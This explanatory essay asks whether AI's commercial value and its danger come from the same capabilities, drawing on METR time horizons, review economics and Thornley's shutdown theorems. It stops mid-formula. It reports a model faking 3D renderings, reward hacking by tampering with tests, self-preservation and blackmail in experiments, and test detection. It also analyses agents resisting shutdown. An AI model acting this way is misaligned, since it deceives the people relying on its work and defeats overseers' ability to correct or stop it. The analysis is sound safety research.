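# Do AI's economic value and its danger come from the same capabilities?

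## What the claim says and how to test it

Companies that sell AI can charge more for it as it needs less human help. A program that can complete a month of bookkeeping or a whole software project is worth much more than one that drafts a single email and waits for approval. Many people who worry about advanced AI think a system is worth paying for because it works unsupervised, handles many kinds of tasks and does them well, and that these same traits would let it do serious harm.

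If the claim is right, developers cannot remove the danger without losing the product's value, and evidence of danger will tend to appear just when stopping has become expensive. If it is right about only some of the traits, developers may be able to get a good deal of value at little risk. The revenue involved is already large. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier.

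### Who makes the claim

Anthropic's founders made a version of this claim in a letter to prospective shareholders. The letter is part of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the 26 October document with which the company applied to sell shares to the public. The founders wrote that to build AI is to harness cognition itself, and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes that sentence and another from the filing, in which the company warned that more autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". The founders' sentence is about people misusing a powerful tool, whereas the company's warning is about AI causing harm that nobody asked for.

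Anthropic's share filing shows that its founders were willing to make the claim to potential investors, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. US law obliges a company to list what could hurt its investors, and lawyers have every reason to list generously. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, picks out a reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is unusual in such a list. But a company selling shares also wants to look like an ordinary business, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays the danger down considerably. He also reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which the company claims it must achieve or lose to its rivals. If that reading is correct, Anthropic's commercial survival depends on one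 of the developments that safety researchers fear most.

Taken alone, the founders' sentence is also rather weak. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in a June 2026 essay on AI policy that every new technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. Fertiliser, for example, is used to grow crops and to make bombs. The stronger claim, and the one worth testing, is that AI's danger grows with its usefulness and that the two are hard to separate.

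Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives a specific version of the stronger claim in his essay Keep the Future Human. The essay is built on a diagram of three overlapping circles labelled autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre worries least about systems in only one circle, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomy), a small language model (generality) or AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go (intelligence). He describes systems in two circles as both more widely applicable and riskier. Systems in all three are artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. He wants nobody to build AGI until its makers can guarantee that it is secure. But he only partly supports the claim, because he also thinks that "Tool AI", his name for controllable systems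 outside the triple overlap, could deliver extraordinary benefits.

More than 100 people from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society, representing 13 countries, met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research, and they reproduced Aguirre's diagram in the resulting document. They wrote that risks generally increase with each of the three traits, and that systems with all three are the hardest to control. Their glossary defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that can do most economically valuable remote work as well as humans. Together, these statements imply that the most valuable kind of AI is also the hardest to control.

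That is weaker support than it looks. The Singapore group borrowed the diagram from Aguirre, and several people from his institute contributed to the document, so the two sources are not independent. Part of the apparent support also comes from how AGI is defined. Anyone who defines AGI as autonomous, general and able to do valuable work has linked value to the risky traits before measuring anything.

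### The terms

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person checking or approving its steps. Generality is how many different kinds of task it can do. Competence is how well and how reliably it does the tasks it attempts. Aguirre and the Singapore group call roughly this "intelligence", but competence is easier to measure. All three come in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and hardly any of another. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually through software tools such as a web browser.

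Danger also covers different kinds of harm. Misuse is harm that a system does because a person directs it to. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot readily correct or stop them. Much harm is neither, such as when an agent misreads an instruction and wipes a customer database. Nobody directed it to do that, and someone can still switch it off.

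The distinction matters for two examples that the Singapore group uses. A robot lawn mower has high autonomy, since it runs unattended, but it has little generality or competence and is easy to control. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have two of the traits, autonomy and competence. The group still rates its loss-of-control risk as negligible, because a car that can only drive has no means of, say, copying itself to another computer or talking its owner out of a repair. The car could still kill someone, and Aguirre counts risks of every kind, which may explain why he sounds more worried about systems with two traits than the group does about the car. On the group's account, loss of control requires some breadth as well as autonomy and competence, though that account rests on reasoning about a hypothetical car.

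Two more terms concern timing. A warning sign is an observation that should raise a reasonable person's estimate of serious future harm from AI. The loss from stopping is what people give up by halting development of new models or withdrawing those in use.

### Three things the claim could mean

The claim that value and danger come from the same capabilities might mean that the useful ability and the dangerous one are identical. Finding a flaw in a program to repair it looks like the same skill as finding the flaw to break in. Engineers call such a skill dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The founders' remark about cognition fits this identity version of the claim. Refuting it for a given skill would require removing the dangerous ability from a system and showing that the useful one remained intact. A model that refuses to write a virus may still be able to,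 so refusal would not show that the ability was gone, and the test would have to include a serious attempt to train it back in. The test would also have to be repeated for each skill, since the useful and dangerous abilities could be identical in hacking but not in chemistry.

A more modest reading is that the abilities are distinct but have a common cause. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on its users' approval. The chatbot becomes more helpful, but it also learns to flatter people and endorse their mistakes. Helpfulness and flattery are different, but the same training signal produced both. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by cheating its measure of success instead of doing what was wanted, can arise in a similar way. Rewarding a model for writing code that passes tests can teach it to program well and also to tamper with the tests. Developers could test for a common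 cause by giving a series of models increasing amounts of the same training. If usefulness rose while the harmful behaviour stayed flat, that training would not be the common cause.

Training the flattery out later would not refute the common-cause version, because the flattery and the value would still have come from one source. The open question would be how large the "safety tax" is, which is researchers' term for the performance or revenue that a developer gives up to make a system safer. A common cause would be tolerable if the tax were small. Under the identity version, no sacrifice would help, because removing the danger would also remove the product.

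The weakest reading is that value and danger rise together in today's systems, perhaps only because of how companies happen to build them. The Singapore group claims no more than this, since it says "generally". We could test this reading by ranking current systems by how much useful work they do and again by measured danger, then checking whether the rankings agree. If they do not, even this weak claim is false. Agreement would be limited evidence about future systems, since a new design could break the pattern next year.

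All these tests can go wrong by confusing a system's ability to cause harm with the harm it actually causes. A system with good safeguards may be able to do something terrible and almost never do it. So if valuable systems had caused no harm, that would be evidence against a correlation between value and actual harm, but not against the claim that value and danger come from the same abilities.

### An accounting of value and harm

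The following accounting is a device for keeping these matters apart. It is not a result from the research literature.

Value = N × s × w

Expected harm = N × r × L

Delegated work, N, is the number of tasks people hand to AI in a given period. The success rate, s, is the share of those tasks the system completes properly, and w is what one success is worth. The harm rate, r, is the share of delegated tasks in which the system does something harmful, whether through error, its own aims or a user's bad intent. Severity, L, is the average loss from one harmful act.

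An invented example shows how the terms interact. A company delegates one million tasks a year to an agent. 90% succeed, and each success is worth $5, so the value is $4.5 million. One task in 100,000 does harm, which makes ten harmful acts, and at $20,000 each they cost $200,000. The next year the company buys a better agent and delegates ten million tasks to it. Now 95% succeed, and each success is worth $10, so the value is $95 million. The new agent does harm only once in 500,000 tasks, which makes twenty harmful acts. But because it has access to the payment system, each one costs $200,000 on average, for a total of $4 million. Expected harm is twenty times higher, even though the new agent is one-fifth as likely to do harm on any given task.

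In this example, value rose about twenty-one-fold, so harm as a share of value barely changed. The company would probably be content with that trade, but people outside it might not be if they bear some of the $4 million.

The traits feed into these quantities at different points:

| Trait | Effect on value | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Raises N, because human checking time no longer limits the work | Raises L, because nobody interrupts a bad action halfway |
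| Generality | Raises N, by opening new kinds of work | Can raise L, by giving one system reach into many areas |
| Competence | Raises s, and raises w as harder tasks come within reach | Can raise L, because a harmful act is more likely to succeed |

The table omits the harm rate, r, because it could rise or fall. Competent systems make fewer mistakes, which lowers r, but removing human checks lets more of the remaining mistakes through, which raises it. The share of harm due to misuse depends on who the customers are and how well the safeguards work.

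In Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre gives a reason not to expect automatic improvement. Engineers must understand flight better to build a better aircraft, he argues, whereas developers grow an AI system through training and can make it more powerful without understanding it any better. But sellers have a commercial reason to lower r. The Singapore group reports that doubts about the reliability and security of agents are already holding back their adoption, so a high r reduces sellers' N. That incentive seems real for harms that customers feel. It is much weaker for harms that fall on strangers, and Aguirre expects companies to leave many of those for everyone else to deal with.

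N appears in both formulas, so some danger comes with value, just as more driving means more crashes, other things equal. N cancels when one formula is divided by the other, so whether a task is worth delegating depends on whether s × w exceeds r × L. Total harm, however, stays level only if r falls as fast as N × L grows. Commercial aviation carries many times more passengers than it did in 1970, yet kills fewer of them. Whether AI can do the same is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement over the claim is about r and L.

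The accounting has a serious limit, which is that L is an average. Averages suit losses that people can absorb and recover from, like the twenty expensive mistakes above. They mislead when a single act could be irreversible, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, because no later year's profits make up for it. For acts of that kind the chance of even one matters more than the mean. If each task has a probability q of causing an irreversible disaster, and tasks go wrong independently of one another, then

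P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in a billion, the chance is about 10% after 100 million tasks, 63% after a billion, and nearly 100% after ten billion. Nobody knows the true value of q, and it may be zero for most systems. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because copies of one model share their flaws. A shared flaw could have no effect for billions of tasks and then appear everywhere at once, and a long record of small, tolerable harms would have given no warning of it.

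### The inference about timing

The same accounting shows why many people expect warnings to come late. The number of harmful acts is N × r. The value lost by switching the systems off is roughly N × s × w for each period, plus the cost of going back to older ways of working. Both grow with N. While N is small, switching the systems off would lose little, but incidents are rare and easy to dismiss. By the time incidents are common enough to persuade people, firms have reorganised around the systems. Aguirre describes the end point in Keep the Future Human, where competition pushes people to delegate one decision after another until they could no more turn off the systems than they could turn off the oil companies. Some of the cost of stopping may even build up before the systems do the work, because firms commit money to computing in advance. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing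 alone at roughly $800 billion.

The inference has a gap, however, because warning signs need not come from systems already in use. Researchers can test a model before any customer has it, when N is close to zero, and the Singapore group counts attempts at self-preservation and blackmail in controlled experiments as possible early warnings of loss of control. The group also notes that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes such results harder to trust. So the timing depends not only on whether value and danger share a source, but also on what evidence would persuade the people able to stop, and how early that evidence can exist. Do convincing warning signs appear while companies and governments would still accept the losses from stopping, or only afterwards?

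## What is gained and lost when people stop checking an AI's work

Autonomy is the easiest of the three traits to put a dollar value on, because without it somebody must be paid to check the work. Suppose a firm uses an agent for a bookkeeping task worth $40. Computing costs $2, and having an employee review the result costs $30. The firm nets $8 per task with review and $38 without it, nearly five times as much, before any losses from errors.

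Now say that 1% of tasks contain a harmful error that the reviewer would catch and fix. The harm rate r for unreviewed work is then 0.01, and L is the average loss per error. If review costs c, dropping it pays as long as

r × L < c

Here, skipping review saves money until L reaches $30 ÷ 0.01 = $3,000. Plenty of bookkeeping mistakes cost less than that to fix, so the firm would be sensible to stop checking a lot of its work. It would also delegate more, because some tasks are profitable only without review. A task worth $20 loses $12 with review but earns $18 without it, before the cost of errors.

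A firm has less reason to review an AI's work when others bear part of the loss. Suppose the average error costs $10,000 and the firm pays only a tenth of that, while its suppliers and customers absorb the rest. The expected loss is $100 per task, of which the firm bears $10 and outsiders bear $90. The firm then nets $28 per task without review, which is more than the $8 it nets with review. Counting everyone, unreviewed work loses $62 per task and reviewed work gains $8. The average error would now have to cost more than $30,000, up from $3,000, before review paid off for the firm, even though the agent is the same. A law that made the firm pay in full would bring that threshold back to $3,000, at least for losses the firm can afford. A company with $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it has little reason to worry more about a $1 billion accident than a $1 million one.

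### Why checking stays expensive

Review also takes time, and this matters more as agents get faster. Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the gain from speeding up one step of a process is limited by the time the other steps take. If an agent takes 20 minutes on a job and a reviewer takes 40, removing the review would cut the total time by two-thirds, while even an infinitely fast agent would cut it by only a third. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are already typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

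A second AI can review the work instead of a person, but it may overrate it. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, tried this on the Remote Labor Index, a test in which agents attempt real freelance projects. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that AI judges the researchers had calibrated on older models overrated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold and that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked renderings, and a reviewer could detect this only by opening the model file and inspecting the geometry. Judging the work took much the same skills as doing it. The AI judges still ranked the systems roughly correctly, so they may help decide what a person should check.

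Even a crude filter of that kind could be worth a lot. Suppose the invented firm can pick out the riskiest tenth of its tasks, and that tenth contains 80% of the harmful errors (the 80% is only a guess). Reviewing only those tasks costs $3 per task, averaged over all tasks, and leaves harmful errors in 0.2% of them. If each error loses the firm $3,000 on average, it nets $29 per task, compared with $8 whether it reviews everything or nothing. Whether autonomy's value and danger can be separated depends heavily on whether people can build such filters.

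### What can go wrong without a check

Permission to act produces both the value and the damage. An agent allowed to install a repair on a live website can also install a broken one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from "agency", which it defines as the capacity to carry out intended actions and which depends partly on the tools a system has. An agent that can only use a calculator might run unsupervised all day without being able to break anything, while one with a web browser, a file system and the ability to run code might have little autonomy because it constantly stops to ask for permission.

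When an agent has wide access and nobody checks its work, a small early mistake can grow. Suppose it mistakes an original folder for the backup and decides to delete it. A person approving each step would probably notice. Without that person, the agent deletes the original and may work for hours as if the files still existed. Reviewing the finished job would reveal the mistake but would not bring back the files. The agent's permissions limit the damage, since an agent with permission only to read one folder cannot erase a company's records.

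Speed makes it even harder for people to intervene. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the US firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Branwen finds this unsurprising, because a high-frequency trading firm that involved many people in its trading decisions would be too slow to make money. So when its software fails, people struggle to work out what is happening before the losses mount.

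Some protections cost much less than a reviewer. A firm can keep backups, cap what an agent may spend, or give it an account that cannot delete anything. A $500 spending cap does not affect tasks that need less than $500. These limits reduce L without slowing the work much, though they rule out jobs that need broad access.

Human review also does not always help much. Branwen argues that as people come to trust a system, they check it less and lose the skill to correct it, like drivers who follow satellite navigation wherever it sends them. If the bored reviewer in the bookkeeping example catches only half of the errors, dropping review saves money until the average loss reaches $6,000, because the firm gives up less protection than it thought it had.

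### Does competition turn advisers into agents?

One proposed answer is to build AI that only advises. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in the early 2010s that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it. He called this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would calculate the best action and then carry it out. (Aguirre's "Tool AI" is broader and includes some systems that act.) Branwen's essay is a reply to Karnofsky's proposal, in which Branwen argues that advisory systems will lose out for two reasons.

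The economic reason to stop checking an AI's work is that people want the result more than the advice. A traveller wants to arrive without driving. A firm that keeps a person between the AI's advice and the action is slower and pays more, so it loses business to rivals. Branwen's best example is "advanced chess", in which human players team up with chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked from the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, by his account, victories increasingly came from exploiting the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

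Chess and trading are favourable cases for the argument, however. Results arrive within hours or milliseconds, so it's easy to find out that the human has become a hindrance. A badly drafted contract, by contrast, may cause no trouble for five years. Where results come slowly, a firm has less reason to trust an unsupervised agent, and may gain no competitive advantage by doing so. The firm might also take the absence of early problems as evidence of a low error rate and stop checking too soon, which would be worse.

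Branwen's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful. A system that can choose which examples to learn from, or how long to think about a hard question, learns more efficiently than one that can't. AlphaGo learned to play at a professional level by predicting human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool if it has enough data to learn when acting does not help, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

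The proof covers the best achievable performance, not harm. Branwen's examples also support less than his argument needs. Most of the actions he lists take place inside the computation or during training, such as deciding which part of an image to examine, and AlphaGo's games against itself took place entirely on computers. None of this requires giving an AI permission to act in the outside world, for example by sending a payment. A company could train a model on millions of simulated actions and then sell it as an adviser whose every proposal needs approval. So the second reason explains why developers train AI through trial and error, but it does not show that customers must leave the finished product unsupervised. Whether such training also makes a system harder to stop is a separate question.

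The evidence since 2016 is mixed on how much intelligence depends on acting. Language models got most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which is closer to Karnofsky's idea of a tool. But trial-and-error training then drove much of their progress in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes.

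Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters or worry about many systems failing together "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. Aviation suggests that such exceptions can last. Airlines still carry two pilots, decades after autopilots took over most of the flying, because regulators insist on it. Branwen doubts that the pilots make flights safer on balance, and if he is right, the example is more striking. His argument establishes that there is pressure towards agents, but a rule or a large enough liability can outweigh it. The pressure is strongest where checking is expensive and the people deploying the agent escape most of the losses.

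### How much agents can do alone

METR's best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to complete software tasks and record how long they take. They then run AI agents on the same tasks and fit a curve to the results. In simplified form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A horizon of eight hours means that the agent has an even chance on tasks that take an expert eight hours. It does not mean that the agent can work alone for eight hours, which METR says outright because so many readers assume it.

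METR published the latest estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply it about tenfold in a year. At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

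The trend is more reliable than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long tasks are a particular weakness. METR (2026) disclosed in January that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The November update added much longer tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a different problem. Its study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

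The 50% success rate is the bigger limitation when deciding whether to check an AI's work. A firm that drops review wants to know how long a task can be before more than, say, 1% of the results contain an unnoticed error. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Its main tasks also have answers that a computer can score, so failures show up at once. In the November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

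The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. 新智元 reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 16.1%, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

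Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and the other two had $50, so the gap between them overstates the difference in skill. US export controls also ended Fable 5's run after 218 of the 240 projects, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. The average project was worth about $600. If Fable 5 spent its full budget every time, each accepted project would cost about $930 in computing, plus the cost of paying someone to separate the acceptable work from the failures.

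A system that fails five times in six needs somebody to check its work, even if the firm would save money by not checking. Newer models have come out since July, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall in November. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two in the title, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Low competence therefore still limits autonomy in broad professional work, but much less so in coding, where tests expose many failures with little effort.

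### How much people let them do

The most detailed evidence on what people actually permit AI agents to do is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company examined sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. It used Claude to classify this data because privacy rules kept staff from reading it.

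Most unsupervised runs in Claude Code were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest runs, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. They grew smoothly, without a jump at each new model release, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the whole explanation and that people were giving the agent less freedom than it could handle. Anthropic also cites METR's five-hour horizon for Opus 4.5, but warns that the two measures are not directly comparable. The smooth growth is better evidence than this comparison, which is weak because an agent several times faster than a person might finish a five-hour task in 45 minutes.

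People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic reads this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That seems plausible, though people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may attempt harder work. Watching also protects against less than approval does, because a user may interrupt only after the agent has done something that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

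Claude classified 73% of the customer-built agents' actions as having some human involvement. This is probably an overestimate, because Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, so people checked less often when the work was harder to check. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a simple safeguard is to require approval for those and let the rest run. This would still interrupt about 55% of tasks if an agent takes 100 actions per task and the irreversible ones occur at random. But approving one email takes much less time than reviewing a whole job. The harder problem is that Claude judged each action in isolation, and a series of reversible steps can add up to something that nobody can undo.

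These findings all come from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the customer-built agents' actions were in software engineering. Anthropic also sells the product, and it used the study to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. Use has grown since then. In a later study, covering sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the average Claude Code user spent 20 hours a week with the tool.

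### Who decides how much autonomy to allow

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy doesn't have to come with capability, because developers choose the level of autonomy and can choose a low one for a very capable system. They describe five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The same model with the same tools can work at any of them. Asked to research AI's effect on the US economy, it might suggest search terms while the user does the work (operator), or plan and run the project itself and ask for the user's preferences along the way (consultant).

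*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper published by the research organisation GovAI, lends this some support. It proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that runs it, without setting it a task. If inspectors can assess autonomy from the code around a model, developers can also change it by changing that code. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and even among experienced users, fewer than half of sessions ran on full automatic approval.

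The usual reply is that developers may have the choice in principle, but market pressure determines what they choose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superhuman AI, points out that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The approval habits of Claude Code users fit this account, since Anthropic set a cautious default and many of its best customers switched it off.

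Both sides can be right, since one describes what developers can do and the other describes what they have reason to do. Reducing autonomy leaves the model's skills intact, so the value and the danger of acting unsupervised are not identical in the way that finding a software flaw to fix and finding one to exploit may be. But it adds a safety tax, which in the bookkeeping example is $30 per task for full review and $3 for targeted review. At $30 the market reply is strong, and many firms will drop review unless a law or a large liability stops them. At $3 a firm might well keep it by choice. Cheaper checking would therefore weaken the link between autonomy's value and its danger, even if the agents got no safer.

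It is much less certain how dangerous highly autonomous systems are in the first place. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) graded 19 studies of traits that might lead to loss of control. One of the traits was agency, defined as a mixture of autonomy, generality and the complexity of a system's goals. Three of the researchers scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence on agency "weakly plausible" because it came from few studies, narrow experiments or both. This rating describes the strength of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. No study of any trait scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use.

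Uuk works at Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, whose critics would not expect such a modest verdict. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier and had time horizons of a few hours at most. The review also covers only systems that actively resist oversight, not the gradual handover of decisions that Aguirre fears.

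## Whether pursuing goals well makes a system resist being stopped

A firm that stops checking an AI's work can start again whenever it likes, unless the AI gets in the way. Some researchers think a sufficiently capable AI would, arguing that skill at reaching distant goals brings a tendency to resist interference, including attempts to switch the system off. If they are right, the skill customers pay for would itself lead towards loss of control, and developers couldn't train the danger out without making the product worse.

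### Why most goals give a reason to keep running

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012. An agent that has to fetch coffee can't do so after someone switches it off, so staying on helps it even if it doesn't care about its own existence. The same is true of an agent that has to prove theorems or sell shoes. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that a few intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals. Besides self-preservation, the usual list includes keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources.

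Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, connects this thesis to economic value. He considers systems that are very good at something that confers power, such as hacking or scientific research, and that also have agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to predict, for example, what would happen if the system tried to stop people turning it off. AlphaGo plans, but it models only a Go board, so its plans can't account for the people who run it.

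Carlsmith thinks planning and strategic understanding are both very useful in an AI. Launching a product or running an experiment means choosing actions for their results, often with little room for trial and error. An AI that advises on business strategy also has to understand who controls what. But an AI with that understanding would also recognize that being shut down would end its plan.

Carlsmith describes as "quite poor" the record of people who claim that AI will need whatever ability humans use for a task. Self-driving cars, for example, manage without much big-picture understanding. He also treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false. In one example, an AI that runs an electrical grid has a faulty objective and sends electricity only to town A during storms. It might plan cleverly towards that objective and still never consider hacking into more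 computers or blocking the engineers who come to correct it. Carlsmith thinks such a system is possible but may be hard to train, because it would have to understand that gaining power would help and consistently ignore this.

One objection is that most people plan well and don't seek much power. Carlsmith replies that people do seek power when it takes little effort. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If AI systems are similar, their good behaviour while it is hard to resist being stopped would be weak evidence of how they would behave once it became easy.

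### Do long tasks require wanting something?

Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues for a much closer connection. AI at the time was bad at long projects and did not seem to want much, and he called these "more-or-less the same fact". By "wanting" he means only a pattern of behaviour, in which a system keeps steering towards an outcome from many starting points and around many obstacles.

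A year-long engineering project might run into a bankrupt supplier, a failed test and a change in the law. A system that finishes the project anyway must be good at getting past obstacles. Soares argues that, to such a system, an operator trying to shut it down is another obstacle. He also expects the system's real goal to differ from the one its developers intended, much as evolution selected humans for leaving descendants and humans then invented birth control. *The Problem* (2024), from MIRI, the research institute where Soares works, similarly holds that superintelligent AI would very likely be goal-oriented and would very likely pursue the wrong goals.

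In the comments on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the argument uses "want" in two senses. A language model "wants" whatever goal its prompt specifies, in that it will suggest ways to achieve the goal and ways around whatever goes wrong. The operator can change what it wants by changing the prompt. The danger comes from wants that the operator cannot change, and success at long tasks doesn't show that a system has any.

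This is a good objection to the tight version of the argument, but Christiano still thinks the worry has some merit. He expects more competent systems to be more likely to want reward, or something that regularly accompanied reward during training. On this common-cause view, the unwanted goal comes from how developers train the system rather than from long tasks as such. Another commenter suggested training an AI on a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of its work, without rewarding the final result. The AI might then aim only to do an hour's work that the rater approves of. The commenter accepted that this could reduce performance, which would make it a safety tax.

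### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, replaced the talk of wanting with exact conditions on preferences. An agent has a preference, for his purposes, if it acts as though it ranked one outcome above another. The problem is to design a powerful agent that meets three requirements:

1. It shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
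3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The hard part is meeting all three together. For example, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) point out in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it switches itself off instead of working.

Thornley's agent has three options. If it chooses Leave, it expects someone to press the button with probability g. Prevent lowers that probability to f, and Cause raises it to h:

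0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1

His first theorem needs six assumptions:

- The agent's ranking of two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a correspondingly lower chance of B.
- It does not care how probability is divided among outcomes that it ranks equally.
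- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts its own next choice.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

An agent that meets all six assumptions and prefers the future in which it keeps running will reliably choose Prevent. One that prefers the future in which it shuts down will reliably choose Cause. The proof compares how likely each option makes the preferred future. If Leave carries a 20% chance of shutdown and Prevent a 5% chance, then Prevent raises the first agent's chance of continuing to run from 80% to 95%. The sixth assumption ensures that the agent has no reason to avoid Prevent.

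An agent that ranked running and shutdown equally would have no reason to touch the button, but the second theorem shows why such an agent is hard to build. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it ranks three facts in a short run equal to two in a long run, it must therefore prefer three in a long run to three in a short run. So each short run can tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long run, at most six are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference that could give it a reason to interfere with the button. The result assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes, which matters for one of the proposed remedies.

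According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent a shutdown, or to cause one if it prefers that. Patience here means willingness to give up something now for more later. Tampering usually takes time or other resources, but this may not deter a patient agent. Thornley thinks a useful fact-finder should prefer 101 facts in the second period to 50 in the first. If it is also indifferent between finding nothing in the second period and being off, it will give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown and find 101 later.

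*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) puts numbers on a similar trade-off. An agent earns one unit of reward per step, and each step carries a probability p of shutdown. It counts reward one step away at γ times its present value, so a γ close to 1 means a patient agent. Fighting off the operators takes one step, costs a further C and ends the risk for good. The two choices are then worth

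Leave: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Fight: γ / (1 − γ) − C

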